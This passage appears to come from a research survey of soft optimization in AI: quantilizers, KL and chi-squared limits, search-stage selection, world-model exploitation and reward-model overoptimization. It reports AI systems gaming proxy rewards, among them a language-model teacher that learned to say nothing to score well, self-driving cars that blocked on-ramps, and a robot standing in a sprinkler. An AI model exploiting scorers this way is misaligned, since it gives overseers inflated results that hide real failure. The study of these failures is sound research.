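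Replacing KL with another measure of distance would not necessarily help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that, under a limit on this distance, the planner raises the probability of only the highest-scoring actions, even if the base is the trusted person herself. The planner in the first section that took the top-scoring plan 1 percent of the time and otherwise chose at random would satisfy a 1 percent limit. A KL limit at least rules out any action that is impossible under the base.

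None of this makes the imitator dangerous by itself. If it becomes a maximizer once in a million samples, ordinary sampling will rarely show it, and a 10-percent quantilizer raises the chance to at most one in 100,000. The theorem matters for planners that select much harder. It also concerns an idealized imitator that no computer could run, because it considers every possible program.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

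Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the effect in a real language model. They used the base version of Mixtral, an open model that only predicts text, to play both a teacher and a student in a written conversation. They then trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, rewarding it based on how positive the student's replies were, which another program rated from 0 to 1. Each conversation was 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

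The teacher had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. Developers normally apply a KL penalty to each token instead, but the experimenters could not make this work. A small penalty stopped mattering once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, and a larger one prevented it from learning anything. They ran the 20-nat version three times and the 10-nat version four times, and discarded one 10-nat run because the teacher had learned much less than in the others.

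The strategy was to write nothing. The student then tended to write nothing back, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The 20-nat teacher used much of its budget early on to establish this pattern, and continuing it then took almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat teacher could not guarantee the student's silence, but it used almost all its budget trying, with moderate success.

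OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher against 10-nat teacher | Untrained, 84.7% | Untrained, 71.0% |
| Untrained teacher against 20-nat teacher | Untrained, 88.7% | Untrained, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if its probability under the base model was about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the base model's imitation of them, as the theory predicts.

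When the experimenters doubled the length of conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total divergence budget the same, the 10-nat teacher gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat teacher gave them more often. The average divergence per token halved, so a developer watching only that figure would have thought the longer conversations were closer to normal.

The experiment is good evidence that a planner can easily redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It does not test whether maximizing reward is itself simple, because silence is easy to describe whatever the reward is. The evidence also comes from only six runs on one task, with another language model as the judge, and the harm was no worse than rudeness.

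### Asking for help when the hypotheses disagree

The proposed remedy is an imitator that underestimates how likely actions are. It keeps only the hypotheses with enough weight, and for each action it uses the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two hypotheses remain about what a person will do with a kettle. One assigns 70 percent to pouring and 30 percent to putting it down. The other assigns 50 percent to pouring, 40 percent to putting it down and 10 percent to throwing it. The imitator then assigns 50 percent to pouring, 30 percent to putting it down and zero to throwing it. With the remaining 20 percent probability, it asks a person for help.

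If the imitator keeps the true hypothesis in its set, it never gives an action more probability than the person does. A KL limit measured from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as one measured from the person. The same reasoning repairs the quantilizer's bound, since 1/q times an underestimate is no higher than 1/q times the person's own probability. Designers can make the true hypothesis as likely as they wish to stay in the set by lowering the threshold for keeping hypotheses. A lower threshold leads to more disagreement and more requests for help, but the requests become rare over time, in the sense that the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over an unlimited future is finite.

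Nobody knows how to run this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all omit the same hypothesis. They also accept that preventing radically inhuman behaviour may limit how far a planner can surpass people.

That limitation drew the main criticism in an online discussion of the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One commenter said that the plan works until somebody wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves, and that superhuman work needs a more direct definition of good and bad. Another replied that rewards have limits too, and that people who can judge what deserves a reward in a new situation can probably also judge what normal behaviour would look like there. The first answered that rewards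 extend further than judgements of normal behaviour, because a person can sensibly reward a chess victory or a cure for malaria even if she would never have taken the steps that led to it. This is true of outcomes, but rewarding them leaves the planner free to take steps she would have forbidden had she understood them.

A third participant compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Combining several levels of detail can make image classifiers harder to fool. A KL penalty might likewise apply both to individual tokens and to a summary of the whole conversation, where a teacher who never speaks would stand out. The participant noted that someone would have to test whether a language model would assign low probability to a summary of strange behaviour.

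## Selection that happens before the final choice

Every limit described so far is measured relative to the distribution that the final choice rule draws from. But that distribution is rarely an unfiltered sample of plans a person might try. The planner searches first, discarding low-scoring plans and exploring further around high-scoring ones. Its developers may also have trained the candidate generator to propose plans that score well, so most of the selection can happen before the soft rule is applied.

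### Counting selection by stage

Suppose a planner scores a million equally likely plans, keeps the best ten and picks one of those at random. Each of the ten had one chance in a million under the base distribution and now has one chance in ten. The density ratio is 100,000, which is 16.6 bits of selection. Argmax would have applied 19.9 bits, so the random draw removes only 3.3 bits. Choosing at random from the top 1 percent of the million, or 10,000 plans, applies 6.6 bits.

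Now suppose that five of the million plans fool the scorer and outscore all the others.

| Procedure | Plans it might pick | Bits of selection | Chance of a plan that fools the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all plans | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.0005% |
| Random draw from the top 1% | 10,000 | 6.6 | 0.05% |
| Keep the best ten, then draw at random | 10 | 16.6 | 50% |
| Argmax | 1 | 19.9 | 100% |

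If ten plans fooled the scorer instead of five, they would fill the whole shortlist, and drawing from it at random would be no safer than argmax. The draw from the top 1 percent would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking one of them.

When selection happens in stages, the density ratios multiply, so the bits of selection add. If a search keeps the top 1 percent of plans and a 10-percent quantilizer then draws from the survivors, the system as a whole is a 0.1-percent quantilizer. Its expected hidden cost can be 1,000 times that of the base distribution, although someone who looked only at the last step would expect a factor of 10.

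No final choice rule can undo this selection. The probabilities of the ten surviving plans must add up to 1, so at least one plan has a probability of at least 0.1 and a density ratio of at least 100,000. The KL divergence from the original distribution over the million plans is at least 16.6 bits.

Softmax can seem to apply especially little optimization pressure when it chooses from a shortlist. If the million scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the ten best typically lie within about 0.6 of one another. Softmax at temperature 1 then picks the top-scoring plan from those ten about one time in seven, not much more often than a uniform draw would. When it chooses from all million plans, as in the earlier example, it picks that plan less than once in 10,000 times.

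In theory, a planner can reduce this early selection by searching less, as the sampled quantilizer does when it considers only 1,000 plans and keeps ten. The selection pressure depends on the ratio of plans considered to plans left for the final choice, so fixing only the number left does not limit it.

### Tree search with a soft last move

In a real planner the stages are harder to see. Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind used in its board-game program AlphaZero, builds up a tree of possible moves and replies by repeating four steps, often hundreds of times per move:

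1. Starting from the current position, the program goes down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest total of estimated value and an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves it has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position. A neural network proposes moves from there and gives each one a starting probability.
3. A network estimates how good the new position is.
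4. The program adds that estimate to the running average for every move on the path that led there.

After searching, the planner can play the most visited move, or it can soften the choice by picking each move with probability proportional to n^(1/T), where n is the move's visit count and T is a temperature. AlphaZero picked some of its moves this way in training games to make the games more varied.

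Only the final choice of move is softened. Step 1 is an argmax, and the program applies it at every position on every descent. Steps 3 and 4 only estimate and average, but they average over positions that step 1 selected. The network in step 2 may not be neutral either, because AlphaZero's developers trained it to imitate the visit counts of earlier searches.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there are twenty possible moves with equal starting probabilities. The search overrates one at 0.9 and estimates the others at 0.5, and these estimates stay fixed. Each move's exploration bonus is 0.05 × √N/(1 + n), where N is the number of descents so far and n is the number that began with that move. After 800 descents, the search has tried the overrated move 743 times and each of the others 3 times.

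| Descents | Chance of the overrated move at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 93% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 97% | 58% |
| 80,000 | 99% | 71% |

Applying softmax directly to the twenty scores at temperature 1 would pick the overrated move only 7 percent of the time. The visit counts turn a modest difference in score into a very large difference in odds, and a longer search makes the final choice less random at the same temperature.

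Softening the final choice helps even less when the scorer's error is deep in the tree. If the scorer overrates a position ten moves ahead that most opening moves can lead to, the greedy descents will reach it from most opening moves. The planner may then choose its first move almost at random and still head toward that position.

### Searching harder in a learned model

A chess program can calculate exactly what each move does, but planners that work with robots or images usually have to learn their predictive model from data. A search can then select plans that score well because the model is wrong about them. Researchers call this model exploitation. The phrase became standard after 2018, though complaints about controllers that exploit model errors go back at least to the 1990s.

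*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this round by round. The tasks included steering through a door between two rooms and moving a cube with a robot arm. The planner used published predictive models to estimate where each sequence of actions would lead, and looked for the sequence whose predicted end was closest to an image of the goal.

The cross-entropy method, one of the planners tested, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model rates best, fits a new distribution to those and samples again. After 30 rounds, it carries out the average of the final distribution. Keeping the best tenth amounts to 3.3 bits of selection per round. Because each round starts from the previous round's distribution, the 30 rounds could add up to roughly 100 bits, even though the planner scores only 9,000 sequences. Picking the best of 9,000 independent draws would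 amount to 13 bits. Counting scored candidates can therefore badly understate the selection in a search that uses earlier results to generate new candidates.

Tian and colleagues carried out the plan after every round of search to measure the effect of searching longer. On the Wall task with the DINO-WM model, the plan succeeded in 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, even though the predicted results kept improving. By round 30, the planner no longer solved 52 percent of the problems it had solved at some earlier round.

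At round 10 of the search, on average 85 percent of a predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their true results. By round 20, only 44 percent did. The rest was model error, so the search was increasingly selecting for that error.

Much of the error came from the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving one. The model learned both and passed the usual accuracy check, but it underestimated how far an action would move the agent. As a result, the search chose actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39 to 82 percent. Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data raised it only to 52 percent.

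Longer search did not always do harm. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved earlier in the search, and the other six lost 8 percent or less. The model's predictions did not reliably distinguish the plans that would fail. The predicted end of a bad plan usually looked as realistic as that of a good one, which is unsurprising because the search had selected plans whose predicted ends looked right.

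Another planner in these tests, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), softens its choice by giving better-scoring candidates exponentially more weight, much as softmax does. In its published form, it carries out a sampled plan. On Wall, that sampled plan succeeded 24 percent of the time with DINO-WM and 56 percent with a model called JEPA-WM. The average plan did slightly better with JEPA-WM, at 60 percent. Sampling at the end of the search gave no visible protection.

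Changing what the search selected for worked much better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the total action between two successive predicted states, then penalized plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. With this penalty, MPPI's success rose to 55 percent with DINO-WM and 94 percent with JEPA-WM. They did not try a quantilizer that draws from unsearched action sequences, so the results count only against softening after a hard search.

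Machine translation produced a purer case some years earlier. A translation program assigns a probability to every possible output and normally uses beam search to find a likely one, extending a handful of promising partial sentences one word at a time. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne built a search that was guaranteed to find the most probable output. For more than half of the English sentences they translated into German, that output was empty. Every added word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, which favors short outputs. Beam search worked well because it usually failed to find the most probable output.

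An empty translation can be the single most probable output and still be very improbable, because the rest of the probability is spread over a vast number of reasonable sentences. Sampling from the whole distribution would then rarely produce an empty translation, but sampling from only the ten most probable outputs, if an exact search found them, might produce almost only empty or very short ones.

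A better predictive model can still be exploited if it is imperfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where policy A is actually better than policy B, but the model predicts that B is better. The paper proves that if the model's ranking of policies differs at all from the true ranking, and neither ranking has all policies tied, then any large enough set of policies contains such a pair. A set is large enough if it includes some policy and every slight variation on it. The set of all policies that give every action some chance meets this condition, so the theorem still applies when policies are required to be random. It also applies when only near-optimal policies are kept.

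A reversed pair may be trivial, though, and a planner may never come across it. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead one can plan before large reversals become possible. Let γ be the factor by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay, so that 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's predictions for a single step and the real probabilities. If rewards per step run from 0 to 1, no pair of policies can be reversed by more than ε, in both the model and reality, as long as

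1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For a tolerance of ε = 1, which is one step's full reward, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/√δ steps. This is 11 steps for a model that is off by at most 1 percent per step, and 101 steps for an error of at most 0.01 percent. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon about ninefold. The result assumes a finite number of situations and actions. It covers the worst case, so a particular planner may do well far beyond this limit.

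### Generators trained towards high scores

The selection described so far comes from a search that runs during planning. Selection can also happen months earlier, when developers train the generator.

Images illustrate the difference between optimizing an input directly and selecting from a generator's samples. Tian and colleagues show a mosaic of coloured blocks, optimized against an image classifier, that the classifier labels a tabby cat with 99 percent probability. Suppose instead that a program trained to produce realistic faces makes 10,000 pictures, and we keep the five that a face classifier scores highest. One participant in an online debate about planning bet that all five would still be faces. Keeping five of 10,000 pictures is about 11 bits of selection, but it can exploit the classifier's flaws only if the generator sometimes produces pictures that exploit them, and a good generator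 turns almost any input into a natural-looking face.

His opponent largely agreed, but pointed out that the example depended on the generator not being trained on the classifier's ratings, since that would teach it to produce the pictures that fool the classifier. Without that training, if it takes n bits of selection to get such a picture, selecting with slightly fewer than n bits is safe, but nobody knows n in advance.

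Training also applies selection, which anyone who inspects only the final stages will miss. Suppose a generator proposes a certain harmful plan once in a million samples, and training on the proxy score raises that to once in 100. A 10-percent quantilizer drawing from the trained generator could then pick the plan one time in ten. The record of the final choice would show the quantilizer's 3.3 bits of selection but omit the 13.3 bits from training.

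Language models are now routinely trained this way. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers reward a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct, which is possible in mathematics and programming. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximizing the average reward can lead a model to put much of its probability on single outputs. Researchers track this with entropy, which falls as probability concentrates on fewer outputs. According to *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), experiments consistently find that entropy falls rapidly during such training. *STARE* (2026) adds that a model's answers to the same question become alike.

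A model's entropy can fall without the model losing anything useful, so researchers also count how many problems it can solve when given many attempts. Suppose that before training, a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. It solves about 10 of them on the first try and nearly all of them if it gets 100 tries at each. If training makes it always solve 60 of the problems and never the other 40, its first-try score rises from about 10 to 60, while its score with 100 tries falls from nearly 100 to 60.

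The numbers are invented, but experiments have found this pattern. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews work from 2025 in which trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt, but fell behind when each had many. It also cites controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning mostly amplified behaviour already present in the original training data. Both results are what we would expect if training selects among things the base model could already do. A quantilizer selects in the same way, but here the selection is built into the generator.

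Not every loss of variety is bad. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) notes that falling entropy may reflect fewer errors, less redundant wording, or the loss of valuable ways to solve a problem. It reserves the term "harmful collapse" for cases where a model uses fewer distinct solution methods and also either solves fewer problems when given many attempts or does worse on unfamiliar ones. Training is meant to concentrate probability on answers that pass a sound check. This becomes a danger for softened planning when the score is wrong, because training then also concentrates probability on answers that the score wrongly rates highly.

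Ordinary sampling from such a model is no longer a soft choice, even though the program still draws each output at random. Raising the temperature afterwards does not restore the original distribution. Suppose a base model gives an ordinary answer 98.9 percent of the time, gibberish 1 percent, and an answer that fools the scorer 0.1 percent. After training, it gives an ordinary answer 9.9 percent of the time, gibberish 0.1 percent, and an answer that fools the scorer 90 percent.

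| | Ordinary answer | Gibberish | Fools the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Trained model | 9.9% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Trained model, temperature 2 | 24% | 2% | 73% |
| Trained model, very high temperature | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A higher temperature flattens the whole output distribution, including the base model's preference for ordinary answers over gibberish. No temperature brings the chance of fooling the scorer close to its original 0.1 percent. Raising the sampling temperature during training doesn't solve the problem either, since STARE reports that it only delays the collapse in entropy. To soften the choice properly, a designer would have to measure the softening relative to the base model as it was before any training on the score.

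### Whether planning has to look for flaws

Search and training may keep finding flaws in the scorer, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether all planning does this or only a particular way of planning.

The boy who scribbled on the blackboard is an example from an argument that searching for the highest-rated plan is only one way to make decisions, and an unwise one. A second boy in the same argument cares about working hard, not about how his mother would rate it. On his first day at school, he realizes that his friends' talk about a video game will distract him in maths class, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and walks off. He compares a few plans and may well rely on his own sense of how good each one is. But he isn't searching for whatever plan would get the highest rating, so he has no reason to consider scribbling on the blackboard.

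On this view, an agent that can reflect on its own thinking would also avoid searches likely to mislead it. It would not choose to spend an hour imagining someone trying to manipulate it, just as a sensible person would not pay a consultant for the most convincing-looking plan possible. It would rule out large parts of the space of plans before scoring any, which would also save computation.

One participant in an online exchange about an AI that should make diamonds argued the opposing case. Suppose the AI's scorer also counts "liemonds", cheap fakes that pass for diamonds. He argued that the AI's planner will find them, because its job is to find whatever raises the score and fakes are the easy way to do so. He did not mean that any part of the AI is malicious, only that the AI has no reason to avoid liemonds.

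His opponent replied that an agent could search in that direction, but that there was no reason to expect it to. Training would have rewarded thoughts such as "study geology to find better ways of making diamonds", but never "look for loopholes in my idea of a diamond". Since fake diamonds are made by different methods, the thoughts that lead to them would have no special appeal to the agent.

The first participant answered that the AI does not need to think about loopholes. If the scorer slightly overrated blue diamonds during training, the part that proposes actions would have learned to favour blue things. Given a bucket of blue paint, the AI might start painting. He also doubted that limited computation would help. A planner that can't consider every plan will miss some that the scorer overrates, but it will miss good ones too, and it would be a strange coincidence if the plans it missed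 were exactly the ones the scorer misjudged.

A thought experiment in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* supports the claim that a search can select a terrible future without malice. It begins with an evil superintelligence that designs a future to be as terrible as possible while still passing some set of tests. It then removes the superintelligence. The terrible futures that pass the tests are still possible, so an unconstrained search through all possible futures can find one even though nobody designed it.

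The robot experiments indicate that an agent running a long search against a fixed scorer can exploit it without intending to. The cross-entropy method has no concept of its scorer and does not look for loopholes. It keeps the sequences with the best predicted results, and on Wall that was enough to lose half the problems it had solved. The same experiments give the other side more support where the search was short or the model was good, since many of those planners ended with plans that worked.

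The second boy is safe because of how he comes up with plans. He considers a few that past experience suggests, and experience has not taught him to aim at ratings. An engineer would have to build a generator with the same property and preserve it as training continued, and much of the remaining doubt is about whether that can be done. So8res, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts a proposal to do this by training an AI around real diamonds. He expects the AI to pick up scattered correlates of the training goal, and thinks the best way to satisfy those would probably be to fill the universe with something that isn't diamond. Neither side has tested its prediction on an agent that plans how to plan.

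### Asking for less effort

One can also try to limit the search directly. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks how to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could paint all cars pink without turning everything within its reach into pink cars. The companion article *Mild optimization* uses the task of painting one car to describe the property he has in mind. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, because it is not trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

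The article distinguishes milder optimization from having a modest goal. Like the house-selling planner with a capped utility, an AI that needs only one pink car can still pursue ever greater certainty, and may use up everything it can reach to increase that certainty. A limit on side effects has a similar weakness. An AI that tries as hard as possible to minimize its impact would search through strange, extreme plans for one that scores well on the impact measure, and might find a flaw in the measure. A slightly flawed measure is more likely to keep working under milder optimization.

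For a planner, the simplest version is to stop the search early, as Simon's homeowner does when he takes the first adequate offer. Tian and colleagues tried this, choosing the number of rounds on a separate set of problems. Success rose from 39 to 56 percent on Wall and from 64 to 68 percent on the task with the cube, and stayed at 77 percent on another navigation task. Short searches did better still when the planner could see where it had ended up and plan again. The published procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, and with a second plan success reached 88 percent.

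Early stopping therefore works, at least when some of the trouble comes from searching too long. It helped less than correcting the data, which brought a single 30-round search on Wall to 82 percent. It also requires choosing a stopping point, which Tian and colleagues did by carrying out plans and seeing which ones failed. A designer can do that with a simulated robot but not with plans whose failure would be catastrophic.

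*Mild optimization* describes how an AI could soften its last decision and still maximize at every step before it, a problem that is harder to fix with a stopping rule. Thinking involves many small choices, such as which idea to pursue or which part of a plan to improve, and at each one the AI can take the highest-ranking option as easily as a random good one. Limiting the AI's own effort would not necessarily help, because the AI, like a satisficer, might easily build a helper that optimizes hard. The article proposes counting the helper's optimization against the first AI's limit, but leaves open how to measure it.

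## Sampling and limits on drift in language models

Much of the evidence on soft selection and early stopping comes from language models. Developers want a model to give replies that people would rate highly, but people cannot rate every reply. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies and then scores new ones. The score is a proxy for people's ratings, and two common ways to raise it are best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

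### Why both methods are soft

Best-of-n draws n replies from the language model and returns the one with the highest score. Taking the argmax over a small random sample is a softer choice than taking it over everything the model could have written. If the model writes a reply x with probability b(x), then x appears n × b(x) times in the sample on average, so best-of-n returns it with probability at most n × b(x). Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a 1-percent quantilizer, and Taylor's bound applies to it too.

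The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula if no single reply is likely and no two replies tie. Let u be a reply's percentile under the base model, from 0 to 1. The winner is at or below u only if all n replies are, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's density ratio is n uⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln u over winners is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.40 nats (2.0 bits) for n = 10 and 5.91 nats (8.5 bits) for n = 1,000. When some replies are likely enough to appear more than once, the formula is only an upper bound. For example, a model that always wrote the same reply would have a divergence of zero for any n.

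A quantilizer with the same cap selects slightly more strongly than best-of-n sampling. With a cap of 10, its divergence is 3.3 bits and its choice is on average at the 95th percentile, compared with the 91st for best-of-10.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. With a KL penalty, the ideal result is the softmax over the base model derived earlier. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, because finding the probability of even the next word would require summing over every possible continuation. Developers therefore train the model to approximate it. *Scalable Soft Optimization* counts this training as a form of soft optimization, but only as a baseline to improve on.

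The two methods are closely related. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes best-of-Poisson, which takes the best of a random number of replies, where the number is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. Softmax achieves the lowest possible KL divergence for a given average score, and best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of that minimum if the scores are percentiles.

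### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimizes such a score too far. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human raters. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a version of GPT-3 against each small model and checked the results with the large one, whose score they treated as the true value.

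The true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these curves fitted the true score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger reward model had a smaller β, which means a later and higher peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 replies, then tested its predictions on samples of up to 60,000.

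On the first curve, the true score falls back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, best-of-n would need about 24 million samples to lose all its gains. For reinforcement learning the factor is about 7.4, but that point is much easier to reach, because divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

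Of the two methods, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence, both to raise the true score and to lower it, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score.

Most of the training runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score that a run could reach at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the true score. Its effect on the true score was the same as stopping the training early. The experimenters caution that this may depend on the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty is useful only to developers who know roughly where the true score peaks, which they cannot tell from the proxy score.

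The optimizer's curse cannot explain the fall, since ordinary random errors only make the gains smaller. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They did not think their models could deliberately manipulate the score, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what human raters choose and what they want.

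Direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model, are also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used to describe overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits them too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of replies did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

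### Heavy-tailed errors

Cohen and colleagues objected to KL limits because the base model may imitate people imperfectly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identified a weakness that remains even if the base model is perfect. It depends on whether the scoring errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding s eventually falls more slowly than e⁻ᵏˢ for every positive k.

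A limit on KL divergence also limits the average error when errors are light-tailed, and that error approaches zero as the limit tightens. If errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

A simple version of the construction shows why. Suppose a base model's replies all score at least 1 and the chance of a score above s is 1/s³, so the average is 1.5. Retraining then makes the model exceed a threshold t with probability 10/t, without changing the relative odds of replies on the same side of t. Replies above t score 1.5t on average, so they contribute 15 to the new average whatever t is. The table compares this with a light-tailed case, in which the chance of a score above s is e⁻ˢ and the same change raises the average from 1 to 11.

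| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed model writes ordinary replies 99.999 percent of the time, yet its average score is 11 times what it was. If the extreme scores are errors, people get almost exactly the same replies as before. In the light-tailed case, reaching an average of 11 requires at least 7.6 nats of drift.

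A cap on density ratios would prevent this. In the row for a threshold of 1,000, the extreme replies become 10 million times as likely as before, while best-of-100 can make them at most 100 times as likely. But a cap does not make a heavy-tailed score useful. Kwa and colleagues also consider a planner that picks at random among all the options above a threshold. If the score's errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail than true value does, raising the threshold eventually yields options of only average value, because nearly every very high score is due to a large error. If the errors are independent and their tail is thin enough, the true value of the chosen options keeps rising with the threshold, provided that true value has no upper limit.

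The theorem shows that bad low-divergence policies exist, but training may not find them. Limiting the range of scores rules out these policies but can create a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked light-tailed, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for texts with extreme scores found none that could cause the failure. The best text found scored about 2.6 points above the average reply, but it was so improbable that a model producing it 1 percent of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and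 gain only 0.026 points on average. For the same divergence, best-of-n could choose from about 1.7 million replies.

These results suggest that heavy tails are not the main problem in reward models like these, yet Gao and colleagues' reward models still led to a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value. In one of their examples, true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact for replies more than one standard deviation from the average, but its errors on the mediocre replies closer to the average have a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the top-scoring replies are nearly all mediocre ones with large errors. The success of KL-penalized training so far must therefore depend partly on something other than the penalty.

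### Limits that respond to rare extremes

Several researchers have proposed replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is the average density ratio of the plans a rule picks, minus 1. A random draw from the top 1 percent has a χ² of 99. The planner from the first section that takes the top-scoring plan 1 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random has a χ² of about 100, but a KL divergence of only 0.12 bits. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² rises from about 10,000 in the first row to 100 million in the last, while KL falls almost to zero.

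The average error under any rule exceeds that under the base distribution by at most √χ² times the errors' standard deviation. A limit on χ² therefore bounds this increase for some heavy-tailed errors, including those with a tail of 1/s³, but not for errors with infinite variance.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this into a guarantee for systems that act over many steps. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy. If both rewards are in standard deviations from their averages under that policy, then

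true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy scores are normally distributed. A random draw from the top half then improves true reward by at least 0.25 standard deviations. For the top tenth, the formula allows a loss of 0.06, and for the top 1 percent a loss of 4.1. Even a proxy that correlates well with the goal may therefore not guarantee any improvement under moderately hard selection.

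The effect of a limit also depends on which distribution it applies to. Developers of language models usually compare the probabilities of actions, such as the next word. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for also comparing how often a policy reaches each situation. One of their tests used a simulator of diabetes patients, with a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but its patients ended up with blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

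They tested both choices on five tasks. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and self-driving cars trained on it blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow. In a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes but could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better. Rewards for the traffic and blood sugar tasks are in thousands.

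| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on situations and actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
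| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

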